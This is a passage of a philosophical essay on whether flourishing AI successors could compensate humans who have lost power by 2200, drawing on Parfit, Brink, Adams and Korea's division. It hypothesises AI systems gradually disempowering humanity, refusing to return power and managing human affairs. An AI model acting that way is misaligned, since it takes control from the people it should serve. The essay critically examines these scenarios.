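Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, defend a general version of the independence premise. They hold that the value of being related in this way to a future person depends only on the relation, your life and that person's life, and not on who else you are related to.

People who take comfort from the AI branch need something like this premise. Otherwise, someone could object that the successors would have preserved what matters if humans had died out, but cannot do so while humans survive. The premise answers this objection, but it applies equally to both branches. If the humans' existence cannot lower the weight of the AI branch from 0.5 to 0.25, the AI branch's existence cannot lower the weight of the human branch from 1 to 0.75. We could avoid this result by giving up the premise,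 but we would also lose Parfit's main reason for thinking that branching is about as good as ordinary survival.

Gustafsson and Kosonen defend another principle that conflicts with the best-branch rule. Suppose you are related to the same people in two outcomes. If the first outcome is better for one of them and no worse for the others, it is better for you. Applied to humanity, the principle implies that a future in which both branches flourish is better than the future of 2200, because the humans are better off and the successors fare just as well. The best-branch rule instead gives both futures a score of 50.

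However, neither claim requires us to add the values of the two branches. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Each branch could have its full value on its own, while the value of the two together grows more slowly than their sum. Someone could therefore accept the independence premise and still hold that the human loss makes less difference to the whole when the successors are doing well. The square-root rule is one version of this view.

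### Whether a second life adds less

Parfit's remarks about division give some support to diminishing returns. He counted the doubled years as a possible advantage, but still judged division to be only about as good as ordinary survival. If each resulting life is worth 10, adding them gives 20, which would make division twice as good as ordinary survival.

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether having two continuers is worth more than having one, and observes that Parfit never explained why doubling the years should carry so little weight.

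In Kent's own thought experiment, several 21-year-olds are about to die. Scientists can scan their brains and run each person's future life as software, sealed off from the rest of the world. They could run the same life of one woman, Alice, many times, or run one life each for the same number of different people. All the lives are equally good, and nobody in them knows about the other runs. Kent describes two intuitions about this choice. Replication futility is the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that repeating her life is worth less than running different people's lives.

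He finds it hard not to think that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. But he sees that the usual reason for diminishing returns does not apply. We enjoy the eleventh orange less than the first because we have grown tired of oranges, but Alice cannot grow tired of lives she does not remember.

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the second life in Parfit's operation adds value for you. Suppose Lefty, who has the left half of your brain, will live for forty years, and Righty, who has the right half, will live for only twenty. If Lefty's transplant had failed, Righty's twenty years would still have been better for you than death. Lefty's existence does not take that value away, so Lefty's forty years together with Righty's twenty are at least as good for you as Lefty's forty alone. Giving Righty another twenty good years would be better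 still. Two lives of forty years must therefore be better for you than one.

This argument does not contradict Kent's intuitions, because Lefty and Righty go on to live different lives. But it rules out judging division by the average of the resulting lives. Dividing credit has a similar defect, because the shares of two identical branches add up to 1. Two such branches, each with a well-being of 10, would together score 10, the same as one branch alone.

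Kent's intuitions don't support the square-root rule much either. He argues that if identical copies add little value, copies with tiny differences must also add little. But the human and AI branches share only half of humanity's pattern, so they are far from near-copies. The AI branch also doesn't supply what the humans have lost. If its members govern themselves, their self-government isn't a second copy of the humans', because the humans have none. Kent himself warns against giving some groups of present-day people less weight on grounds of similarity, which he thinks could easily become a disguised way of dehumanising them.

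The rule with the square root ranks futures exactly as adding does, because the larger of two positive numbers always has the larger square root. Under both rules, the same gain in the successors' well-being would make up for the human loss. If the AI branch's well-being rose from 100 to 116, the weighted sum would return from 52 to 60.

The lower figure of 0.53 makes a difference when we compare the loss with something outside the sum, or when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose restoring human influence meant giving up something worth 1 on the square-root scale, such as resources that people value for another purpose. That would be worthwhile to avoid a loss of 1.75, but not to avoid a loss of 0.53. In that sense, disempowerment does matter less when the successors flourish. But a fall in the successors' own well-being from 100 to 84 would also lower the weighted sum by 8 and count as only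 0.53. Applied consistently, the rule makes every loss count for less in a rich enough future, including losses to the successors.

Diminishing returns within each branch would not give this result. Hendrycks discusses a version of his theory in which a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. If we take the square root of each branch's well-being before adding, the human loss is about 1.75 whether or not the AI branch exists, because the successors contribute the same 0.5 × 10 = 5 with or without that loss. To make the loss smaller, we have to pool the two branches before taking the square root, as if they were a single recipient who already had plenty. It is reasonable to say that an extra £100 means less to a rich man, but much less reasonable to say that it means less to a poor man because his brother is rich.

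### Survival as a backup

Another defence of diminishing returns is that a second branch is mainly useful as a backup. Suppose self-reliant humans have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, the AI branch has an 80 per cent chance, and their fates are independent. The chance that at least one branch lasts is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98 per cent. If the humans died out tomorrow, this chance would fall to 80 per cent, whereas without an AI branch it would fall from 90 per cent to zero. The AI branch therefore makes human extinction much less damaging to humanity's prospects of survival, at least if the successors count as a continuation of humanity.

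But in 2200 the humans are alive and have lost their influence, whereas a backup protects content that might otherwise disappear. A second copy of a composer's scores makes a fire in her study much less of a disaster, but it doesn't help her if she is in prison. Hendrycks's *Hamlet* example works well partly because it is about books, and a damaged copy of a play doesn't have a worse life. In our example, the AI branch also backs up only five of humanity's ten parts.

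Disempowerment could make the backup less reliable. If humans came to depend on AI systems for food and electricity so completely that they could not outlive the AI branch, the chance that at least one branch lasts would be only 80 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent that self-reliant humans would have had on their own. To keep the benefit of two branches, people would need to preserve some of the human branch's ability to run its own affairs.

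### Counting the same humanity twice

Adding can lead to double counting if we accept Lewis's view that people overlap before they divide, as Briggs and Nolan (2015) show in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*. Six people are about to share a pie. The first slice, a sixth of the pie, gives whoever eats it 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so one person who ate the whole pie would get 63 units.

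One of the six then announces that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people already share his body. If he gets the whole pie, the other five lose 160 units between them, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total of 3,100. Someone who adds up the well-being of persons should therefore give him the whole pie, even if he will have digested it long before the operation.

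If we applied the same reasoning to humanity, today's people would get extra weight for each AI lineage that will later branch off. If engineers planned 99 AI lineages alongside the human one, a hundred overlapping humanities would exist today, and every present pleasure or pain would count a hundred times.

Lewis suggested counting overlapping people as one at any time when they share all their parts, but Briggs and Nolan reply that this gives only the amount of well-being at a particular time. They think it is more promising to measure the well-being of stages instead of whole persons. Present humanity then counts once, and each branch counts once after the split, as in our example. However, a sum of stages may miss the order of events in a life, and some philosophers believe that a life that begins badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse.

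In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan defends the overlap view against a similar ethical objection from the philosopher Jacob Ross. He thinks Ross has not shown that the view has counterintuitive implications.

Another of Briggs and Nolan's cases is harder for anyone who adds up well-being across branches. A hospital has a machine that divides patients but leaves the resulting people in chronic pain, so each is slightly more than half as well off as the undivided patient would have been. If a patient starts with a well-being of 10, one division might produce two people at 6, and a second might produce four at 3.6. The total rises from 10 to 12 and then to 14.4, so the doctors should apparently keep dividing, even though each resulting person is worse off than the original patient would have been without the machine.

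Measuring stages does not avoid this result, because the extra people after each division are real. The case is a reason to doubt that a higher total always makes a split better, including in our example, where the total rises from 10 to 52. But using the machine seems wrong because a growing total hides how badly each person is doing. Someone who rejects adding for this reason should want a rule that gives the human branch's loss more weight than adding does.

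## Whether gains to AI successors can compensate disempowered people

The doctors with the dividing machine increase total well-being, but no single patient receives all of it. This is the objection from the separateness of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that many people think it acceptable to maximise the good within a single life but wrong to maximise it across lives, because the burdens and benefits then fall on different people.

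Suppose a woman has a painful operation in March that makes her healthy by June. The pain was worth it for her. If the operation had made a stranger healthy instead, she could fairly ask why she had to suffer for it. After humanity splits, each human is in roughly this woman's position, and the AI successors are in the stranger's.

Someone could reply that humanity itself divided, so the humans' loss and the successors' gain both belong to humanity. Parfit's view of nations counts against this. He held that a nation's existence involves only its citizens living together on its territory and acting together in certain ways. He inferred that it is less plausible to treat the nation itself as having rights, and more plausible to look at the people in it. The same seems true of humanity. Saying that humanity gained more than it lost then means only that the successors gained more than the humans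 lost, which the humans may already know.

### Compensating and outweighing

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discussed a case called the Child's Burden, in which we must decide whether to impose a hardship on a child. The hardship will lead either to a greater benefit for the same child in adult life or to a similar benefit for someone else, such as his younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits, because a hardship that helps the child himself is at least not unfair. The future of 2200 resembles the version with the brother, since the human and AI branches both come from the same earlier humanity, and the human branch carries a burden while the AI branch thrives.

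Parfit separated two claims that critics of utilitarianism often treat as one. The Claim about Compensation is that benefits to someone else cannot compensate a person for her burden. Parfit accepted this for benefits to total strangers, but thought that benefits to people we love can compensate us. The Objection to Balancing, which he found in John Rawls's work, is that mere benefits to others cannot morally outweigh a person's burden either. Parfit thought a utilitarian could consistently reject this second claim. She can admit that the happiness of a million people does not compensate one torture victim and still believe that a large enough benefit to others would outweigh the victim's suffering.

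On this account, the successors' flourishing might outweigh the human loss, but it could compensate only those humans who love the successors. Supporters of the Objection to Balancing allow some transfers between people, such as a government taxing the rich to help the poor, because justice can require them. In 2200, however, the same reason would favour the humans, who are the worse-off group.

The humans of 2200 also receive some benefits. Parfit suggested that a benefit is clearly greater than a burden if everyone who could have both or neither would choose both. Suppose an economy run by AI successors adds forty healthy years to every human life. If people would accept the loss of influence to get those years, the years may well compensate them, since the same people bear the loss and receive the benefit. But the successors' happiness plays no part in this, because the extra years would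 be worth just as much to the humans if the successors were miserable or felt nothing.

### How far Parfit's view of persons helps

One could also give the human loss less weight by accepting Parfit's conclusion that the separateness of persons matters less than many philosophers suppose. He drew it from reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time consists in facts such as physical and psychological continuity, with no deep further fact. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, quotes Parfit's remark that, on this view, "Other people are closer." If the separation between lives is less deep, it becomes more plausible to care more about how good experiences are and less about whose they are.

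Parfit thought reductionism could widen the scope of principles of fair distribution and reduce their weight. The scope widens because parts of one life can be nearly as distant from each other as two lives. A boy may be so weakly connected to the man he becomes that imposing a hardship on the boy for the man's benefit is unfair to him. The principles lose weight because the boundaries between lives look more like the borders between countries than the lines between squares on a chessboard.

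Giving distributive principles wider scope makes it harder for successors to compensate humans. If a boy's own adult success may fail to compensate him because he is too weakly connected to the adult he becomes, the success of an AI system that remembers nothing of his life is hardly more likely to compensate him. Giving these principles less weight supports only the claim that the successors' gains outweigh the humans' loss. Parfit said his argument made it more plausible to ignore distribution, but he still found it implausible to give distributive principles no weight.

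Parfit also considered whether good fortune before a division can make up for bad fortune after it. Suppose a man enjoys years of luxury and then divides into Lefty and Righty, who each get less than a fair share. Parfit thought we could defensibly deny that the earlier luxury compensates Lefty, who seems to remember it but never enjoyed it. Similarly, a woman born in 2150 would have had no share in the power humans held over the planet for thousands of years, which counts against the argument that this earlier power balances out human powerlessness in 2200. Parfit noted that few people would let mankind suffer more just to spread suffering evenly over the histories of different nations. It would be just as odd to leave her worse off just to even out the histories of the human and AI branches.

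A more radical argument holds that compensation over time requires the deep further fact, and that because there is no such fact, no later benefit ever compensates anyone for an earlier burden. Only a simultaneous benefit can compensate, as when the view from a mountain makes up for the freezing wind on a climber's face. Parfit thought people could defensibly accept or reject this conclusion. Adams (1989) rejects it in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, arguing that Parfit's examples show at most that compensation requires identity, whatever identity turns out to consist in. The woman who enjoys her health in June is the same person who suffered for it in March, and reductionism does not deny this.

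Adams then draws a different conclusion from Parfit's view of division, one that gives the AI branch a role. If having a future person R-related to you is about as good as surviving, Adams argues, benefits to that person can compensate you for what you bear now. A man who spends his savings on an operation that will divide him could count the happiness of both resulting people as compensation. Likewise, the generation that makes sacrifices to build AI successors might count the successors' achievements as compensation, at least if Relation R can hold between humanity and its successors. But this reasoning applies only to burdens borne before the split. It does not show that Lefty's happiness compensates Righty for a burden he bears afterwards, and the humans of 2200 are in Righty's position.

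Adams also explains why a rival can matter more for rights than for survival. Our practices assume that a past or a future has at most one owner at any time, and many rights are hard to divide, so a second claimant with an equally good case makes a difference. A person's future is also hers to shape in a special way. She can take out a thirty-year mortgage or start a book that will take twenty years because she expects some control over what comes next. Disempowerment reduces this control, and a successor's freedom to plan its own future doesn't restore it.

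Steuwer reaches a similar result while accepting what Parfit says about prudence. He asks us to imagine learning that we will develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone will then torture us. By then we would have few direct links with our present selves, but he thinks the prospect should horrify us just as much as being tortured while healthy. He concludes that whole lives, joined by continuity, can remain the units of moral concern even if Relation R is what matters. The life of a human in 2200 and the life of an AI successor are separate units.

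None of this forbids every trade-off between the branches. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a form of utilitarianism can respect the separateness of persons if it adds up benefits but gives priority to the worse-off. He later went further in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation* (Brink, 2020), arguing that the separateness of persons raises questions about when we may add up benefits but does not settle them. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, argue that gains and losses need different moral weights in trade-offs between people than in trade-offs within one life, and that a concern only with how unequal the outcome is cannot explain this difference. So someone could hold that very large gains to successors justify a small human loss, but she would still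 owe the humans a justification that she would not owe to a single person who had both the loss and the gain.

### Concern in proportion to closeness

Brink offers a more promising way for humans to share in their successors' good fortune. In *Self-Love and Altruism* (Brink, 1997), he notes that psychological continuity holds between people as well as within a single life, and that the two cases differ at most in degree. He develops the idea in a review of Jennifer Whiting's book *First, Second, and Other Selves* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If Tom divided into Dick and Harry, Tom would not literally survive, but his interests would continue in their lives. Friends who talk, share experiences and influence one another for years have a weaker form of the same relation, which can also extend their interests into each other's lives.

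If concern should follow these connections, a human's stake in the successors depends on how closely her life is connected to theirs. An engineer who has argued with the same AI system every day for thirty years, each changing the other's mind, could reasonably feel that some of its success is hers. A bus driver who deals with the successors only when they refuse his requests has a much smaller stake. The successors' flourishing would therefore be a real benefit to some humans, but a small one to most.

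It is unclear how to measure the closeness between us and AI successors, especially over long periods. Steuwer discusses Brink's suggestion that a chain of connections gives more continuity when its links are stronger, and objects that the weakest link would then determine the degree of continuity. St Paul, who changed drastically once, on the road to Damascus, would be less continuous with his younger self than someone who drifted erratically through many smaller changes. By the same measure, successors that changed abruptly in one retraining would be more distant from us than successors that drifted just as far in small steps.

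If the engineer is close enough to her AI colleague to share in its successes, the colleague also shares in her losses, including her loss of influence. The closer the branches are, the more reason the successors have to give power back to humans. It would be strange to use this closeness to console humans without also using it to criticise the successors.

Successors might instead use their continuity with humans as an excuse to control them. *The Just Soul* (2014) argues that even if someone's day self and night self count as separate units of moral concern, they can justifiably coerce and restrain each other much more often than two unrelated people can, because they are physically, psychologically and narratively continuous. For example, the night self might hide the car keys. Successors could claim a similar right to manage human affairs, but they would not have to live with the consequences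 as the people they overruled, whereas a day self and a night self share a body and have to live with each other's choices.

### People who regard successors as their children

Some people think of AI systems as humanity's children, and Parfit's exception for love seems to apply to them. A mother who works nights for years so that her daughter can train as a doctor may feel fully compensated when the daughter qualifies. A man who had devoted his life to building AI successors and loved them might feel the same about giving up his influence, and nobody else is in a position to tell him he is wrong.

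But the exception covers only people who have this attitude. The builder's neighbour may never have wanted successors and may feel nothing for them. Both men have lost the same say over the same town, but the successors' flourishing compensates only the builder. We can't remove this difference by telling the neighbour that he ought to feel like a parent. Brink observes that even parents' concern for a newborn comes after decisions, plans and actions of theirs on which the child's existence and condition depend. The builder has such a history with the successors, while the neighbour may have contributed only some old messages that a company used as training data.

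Love can make a loss easier to bear without making it fair. Suppose a thief steals a mother's savings and gives them to her daughter. The mother might be glad that her daughter has the money, but she can still object that the thief took the decision from her. If her love cancelled that objection, the most devoted parents would have the least protection against theft.

In 2200, AI successors, the supposed children of humanity, hold the power and could also influence what humans feel. If they raised human children to adore them, humans would more easily count as compensated without receiving anything new. We should therefore trust people's reports that they feel compensated only if they could have come to feel otherwise.

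People who lived before the split might regard both branches as their children. Steuwer points out that parents want their children to succeed but don't stop caring about them if they fail. If a daughter runs a company and a son is under house arrest, their parents can be proud of the daughter, and that pride may help them cope. But they would not conclude that the son's confinement matters less, and the son would be appalled if they did.

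### One people in two states

Korea is a real case of one people splitting into two parts that fared very differently. Japan ruled the whole peninsula from 1910 to 1945. Soviet and American forces then occupied it in two zones, and in 1948 each zone became a state. Both states continue the Korea that existed before 1945 and share its language and history. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimated that average income in the North in 2024 was about a thirtieth of that in the South.

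The South's success is very good news for Korean culture, but it doesn't seem to give a farmer in the North less to complain about. If one branch's success reduced the other's complaints, he would have less to complain about than a farmer under an equally poor and repressive government in a country that had never been divided. That is hard to believe, since he is no better fed or freer to speak because Seoul is prosperous. The South's success may even strengthen his complaint, because it shows how people with the same history could have lived.

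Adams observes that most of us think nations can be compensated, although hardly anyone believes in a deep further fact about nations. But after a nation splits, compensating one branch does not necessarily compensate the other. In 1965, as part of a settlement of colonial-era claims, Japan agreed to give South Korea 300 million dollars in grants and 200 million in loans. Japan had ruled the ancestors of people in both Korean states, but the money did not compensate anyone in the North. In 2002, Japan said it would also provide economic cooperation to the North once the two countries had normal relations. If a payment to one branch does not settle the other's claims even for a wrong done to their common ancestor, one branch's good fortune is unlikely to settle the other's claims that arose after the split.

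The comparison with AI successors fails in several ways. North Koreans face poverty and severe repression, whereas the humans of 2200 live in comfort, so in that respect the humans have less to complain about. But the South does not govern the North. A North Korean's main complaint is against his own rulers, and he can hold it without blaming anyone in Seoul. In 2200, the successors hold the influence that the humans have lost, which makes them more like a South that ran the North's affairs and gave northerners no vote.

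Koreans in the two states also belong to the same species, and some have had brothers and sisters in the other state. More than 30,000 northerners have settled in the South. Humans might have no comparable way of joining the AI branch. Even if the successors offered to upload them, it would be unclear whether the people who accepted would survive. Brink cites Aristotle's remark that a good friend would not wish his friend to become a god, because the friend would not survive the change. Brink agrees about gods, but thinks we can wish people great improvements that they would survive. Uploading would let the humans of 2200 escape disempowerment only if it were that kind of improvement.

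### Who agreed and who is responsible

Consent can remove a complaint even without compensation. A woman who freely gives a kidney to a stranger may get nothing in return, but she can't complain that the stranger has it. If people gave up their influence because they wanted AI successors to flourish, the successors' flourishing would matter as the reason for their choice, and the people would not need to benefit from it.

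An agreement of this kind covers only those who make it. People who voted against the transfer could accept that the vote was fair and still object to losing their influence permanently, because the losing side in an ordinary election can try again. People born afterwards would not have voted.

The voters might also try to bind themselves. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Parfit thought she might plausibly regard herself as still bound by that promise after he changed his mind in middle age. Humans in 2100 could similarly ask the successors to keep power even if humans later wanted it back.

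Adams suspects that we side with the young nobleman mainly because we admire his ideals. In his reversed version of the story, a young conservative makes his wife promise never to let him give land away, and both later become more liberal. Adams thinks the promise no longer binds her once her husband has made his present wishes clear. If he is right, a request people made in 2100 gives the successors little reason to refuse them if they change their minds in 2140, and even less reason to refuse their grandchildren.

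People may never vote on giving up power, because they could lose it gradually through purchases, business decisions and laws that each seemed sensible. A woman who uses a cheaper AI accountant has not agreed to the end of human influence. Her situation resembles Parfit's Fisherman's Dilemma, in which each poor fisherman feeds his children slightly better if he does not limit his catch, whatever the others do, but all the children are worse off if nobody limits his catch than if everyone does. Adams, drawing on the philosopher Arthur Kuflik, replies that under ordinary morality the fishermen already ought to make a joint effort, and that it is wrong to take advantage of the others' restraint. The generation before the split could therefore deserve blame for never seriously trying to coordinate, even if no single firm or customer could have prevented the outcome.

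Later humans would have difficulty making this complaint. Parfit pointed out that if your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed. A different policy on AI would have changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, so a woman born in 2150 would almost certainly never have existed under it. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the actual policy made her worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone could even claim that her existence compensates her for her lack of power.

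But she can complain about how the successors treat her now without claiming that the earlier policy made her worse off. Parents who conceive a child may give her everything she has, but this doesn't give them the right to run her life when she is forty. If the successors could safely share power with her and choose not to, she can object, regardless of who made the choices that led to her birth. People who were already alive when humans lost their influence can complain about both the earlier policy and how the successors treat them now.

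### Something better successors cannot replace

Another objection to taking comfort in the AI branch concerns the value of humanity itself. Brink raises a similar issue about friendship. If you cared about a friend only for her good qualities, you should be willing to "trade up" to a stranger who had more of them. Most of us would find that repellent. Brink suggests that our shared history with a friend grounds our special concern for her.

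In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defended the related view that we should value a valuable thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much value it contains. On this view, a village has reason to keep its old church even if it could replace it with a slightly finer one. Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, given its capacities for such things as reasoning, moral judgement, art and science, and that this gives us reason to ensure that it survives. Together these ideas suggest that AI successors could be better than us in every way we can measure and still not be an adequate replacement for us.

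The human branch would not become replaceable just because the successors had the same capacities and shared our history up to the split. Those similarities may mean the successors deserve some of the same concern, and once they existed, Cohen's view would give people a reason to preserve them too. But a couple's first child is no less irreplaceable after they have a second. A more serious limitation of Cohen's view is that he did not think the reason to keep existing things was absolute. If the successors' lives were enormously better than ours, the gain could still justify some loss of what we value now.

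These arguments may also have little bearing on the loss of power, since humanity survives in the future of 2200. A well-run reserve can preserve a rare species of ape for centuries without letting the apes decide anything, and the successors could preserve humans in much the same way. Anyone objecting on Cohen's or Frick's grounds would have to show that self-government is part of what makes humanity valuable. That claim has some support, because people who can no longer decide how their societies should develop have less use for their capacity for moral judgement. But they can still raise children, write music and argue about right and wrong, so much of what Frick values would remain.

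Whether the people of 2200 have a complaint does not depend on whether humanity is irreplaceable. An old church can be irreplaceable, but it has no grievance if the village knocks it down. A woman who asks the successors for a say in how her town is run would be owed an answer even if humanity were nothing special, because she is not asking them to preserve something rare.

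## Judging four futures that humans and AI successors might share

A future like the one in 2200 is better or worse depending on how its humans live, whether its AI successors feel anything, and how closely those successors are connected to us. To see what each of these facts contributes, we can change one at a time in the 2200 future.

In the 2200 future, the humans are comfortable but have no say, and the successors are conscious, happy and strongly connected to present-day humanity. In a harsher version, the successors are the same, but the humans are poor and marginal, getting by in an economy that no longer depends on them. In a third, the humans are comfortable, and the successors run the same courts and laboratories but feel nothing. In the last, the successors are conscious and happy but share little with us beyond mathematics and general knowledge.

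| Future | Does humanity keep what matters in survival? | How good is the whole outcome? | What can the humans complain about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable humans without a say, conscious and connected successors | Yes, in both branches, if Parfit's argument carries over | Very good, but worse than if humans also governed themselves | Losing their say |
| Poor and marginal humans, the same successors | The same | Good in total, terrible for the humans | Losing their say, and poverty that the successors could end |
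| Comfortable humans without a say, successors who feel nothing | Yes, in the human branch | About as good as the humans' own lives | Losing their say when no successor gains from it |
| Comfortable humans without a say, happy successors who share little with us | Yes, but only in the human branch | Very good, unless connection to us affects value | Losing their say |

Numbers can make the answers about value more exact. As before, we assign the human branch a well-being of 10 if it flourishes and 2 if it is comfortable but powerless, and we assign a flourishing AI branch 100. We assign a poor and powerless human branch −5. The value question doesn't depend on whose well-being it is, so we can add these numbers without weighting them by connectedness. The four futures score 102, 95, 2 and 102, in the order of the table. A future in which both branches flourish scores 110.

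### Comfortable humans without a say

This future passes all four tests for a split, so Parfit's argument applies here if it applies to humanity at all. The answer to the survival question is favourable, though humanity would also have survived through the human branch alone. The outcome is 8 points worse than one in which both branches flourish, and the humans' losses account for the whole difference.

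The claims question is harder because, as Bales suggests, successors with moral status might justly have more influence if there were more of them. But in 2200 the governments that humans elect no longer decide much, so humans have less than an equal share of power. Even a permanent minority with equal votes can reasonably ask to run its own schools and towns. The successors could grant this while giving up little, and the less they would give up, the harder it is to justify refusing.

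### Poor humans beside the same successors

Making the humans poor doesn't change the answer to the survival question, because both branches still exist and are as closely connected to present-day humanity as before. The total falls only from 102 to 95. Someone looking at the whole population, which is mostly happy successors, might hardly notice the difference.

The humans would notice it every day, and they would have much more to complain about. A father who can't afford medicine for his daughter can point out that the successors could pay for it without missing the money. He can object to his poverty, to having no vote that could change it, and to the successors' failure to help. The outcome is also considerably worse if we give priority to the worse-off than if we only add up everyone's welfare.

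A comfortable human branch might become a poor one over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models an AI population in which some activity is aligned and benefits humans, while the rest is self-directed and harms them. In the model, the aligned share moves to whatever level makes the AI population grow fastest. If that is less than humans need, AI activity does them more harm than good, and the AI population outgrows them. For example, the AI population might grow fastest when 30 per cent of its activity is aligned, while humans need 50 per cent. Coexistence therefore requires more than some alignment lasting.

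This result depends on the AI population maximising its own growth. Successors who cared about humans could accept slower growth for their sake. But if competition among AI systems favours the fastest-growing ones, these successors might not stay in charge for long.

### Successors who feel nothing

Replacing conscious successors with unfeeling ones reduces the total from 102 to 2, because only the humans' lives can then go better or worse. A visitor might not see any difference, since the same discoveries would appear in the same journals. The figure of 2 assumes that achievements nobody experiences add no value.

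Less weighs against the humans' complaint in this future than in the others, because the successors feel nothing and so can't mind giving up power. Conscious successors might be unhappy to give it up, and their unhappiness would matter morally. However, it is less clear whom the humans should blame. If an automated benefits office wrongly stops a man's pension, he can complain to the ministry that installed the software. By 2200 the people who installed the successors may be long dead, so the humans could have a strong case for regaining their influence but nobody left to hold responsible.

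*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) predicts successors of roughly this kind. In its account, AI systems will become better than people at almost everything, and even self-aware, but without a central nervous system they will never feel anything. The paper concludes that they will therefore never develop the ethical systems they would need to lead society. If its claim about feeling is right, the other three futures are impossible for digital successors. But functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether feeling requires a nervous system. The conclusion about leadership is also doubtful, because a system without feelings might still follow good principles reliably.

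### Happy successors who share little with us

If the successors share little with us, they fail the test of strong connection. Humanity has then not divided, and it survives only through the human branch. The successors' happiness is still good for them, so someone who counts everyone's well-being equally will give this future 102 points, the same as the first.

The result is very different on views that tie value to connection. Suppose the successors' connectedness to present-day humanity is 0.05. If we weight well-being by connectedness, as in Hendrycks's Eigenism without its penalty for redundancy, this future's total is only 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. That is less than the 10 points for a world in which humans flourish and successors never exist, whereas the unweighted total of 102 is about ten times as high. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether to create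 these successors.

Humans would lose as much influence to unconnected successors as to connected ones, but connected successors may owe them more. A company that takes over another firm's business usually takes over its pension promises too. Similarly, successors who claim to continue humanity's plans and intentions can hardly disown what earlier generations promised their children. Successors who share little with us could say they never made such promises, although they would still owe humans whatever the powerful owe to anyone under their control.

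### Who would accept such futures

One reader of Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compared humans to aristocrats in the industrial revolution, who lost relative power but did not necessarily live worse, while many other people gained. Humans could likewise keep their property, trade with AI systems and be protected by the law. On this view, the important distinction is between minds that can feel and those that cannot, so a flourishing AI civilisation might be worth pursuing even if it left humans with relatively little power.

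On this position, happy successors are good whether or not they are connected to us, and the flourishing of successors who feel nothing does not count. This is a good answer to the value question, but the comparison with aristocrats does not show that humans should have less say than other conscious beings. Aristocrats who lost power to democracies usually kept the same vote as everybody else, so their example may show only that humans have no right to permanent privileges over those beings.

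Another participant in the discussion asked whether humans would earn as much on their investments as AI systems did. If they didn't, AI systems could end up owning nearly everything. Suppose each group starts with half of all wealth and reinvests all its returns, with humans earning 3 per cent a year and AI systems 5 per cent. After 200 years, humans would own about 2 per cent of the total but be roughly 370 times richer than at the start. They would be disempowered relative to the AI systems and still very well off, unless the prices of land and energy rose faster than their wealth.

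The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile of gradual disempowerment, accepts that some versions "could look like a utopia". Humans might be happy in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly and ultimately control. Or humanity might one day decide to hand the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. But 80,000 Hours worries that people could hand over control unintentionally and in a way few of them would endorse. Unconscious AI systems might then replace humans, or fierce competition among digital agents might leave a future with little value in it.

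In one hopeful version, benevolent management can make the outcome good, but people can still object that they did not choose their managers. In the other, a decision by humanity would address that objection, at least for those who took part and agreed. Whether the utopia is acceptable depends on how the managers came to be in charge and whether people could dismiss them.

An essay in The Conversation describes a more promising world in this respect. Its author expects humanity to split into several species, as some people enhance themselves or become software while others refuse and declare themselves the "real humans". These holdouts might live in traditional societies beside much more powerful neighbours, as the Amish do in the United States. The essay notes that people's opinions of this future will depend on their values. Someone who wants a peaceful village life may be content as long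 as the village works. Someone who values continuity with our Stone Age ancestors may welcome strange new kinds of human but think AI successors go too far.

The Amish are a useful comparison partly because they are not disempowered in the way the humans of 2200 are. They own their farms, can vote, and largely run their own communities. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade. A human branch with similar protections would keep much of its ability to shape its future, even with little influence elsewhere.

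The essay suggests that if biological humans die out, the most likely cause, present-day dangers aside, will be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and posthuman species. A contract protects the weaker party only if somebody will enforce it against the stronger one, which may be difficult once the successors control the courts. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, relies on persuasion instead. It asks the AI to spare humanity and the ecological conditions people need, and tries to give reasons that are not centred on human interests. People who have to make such a plea have already lost most of the security a contract would give them. Its author hopes the letter will end up in training data but concedes that the attempt is probably quixotic.

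### Who would refuse, and what they refuse

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it good for humans and human values. But he thinks this would be "super hard", and especially unlikely to work if people lose control by accident. He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI systems and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to find a stable arrangement that keeps humans in effective control even though AI systems are better at almost everything. He doubts that humans would survive for long if they failed at Phase 2.

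Mowshowitz could therefore agree that comfortable humans beside flourishing successors would be a fairly good outcome, and still reject every plan that relies on it because he thinks it is unlikely. If he is right, people deciding how much power to give up now should compare keeping control with poverty or extinction, and put little weight on the comfortable outcome.

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family to similar people she has never met. She would not have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She agrees that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she rejects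 choosing extinction for the sake of a better successor.

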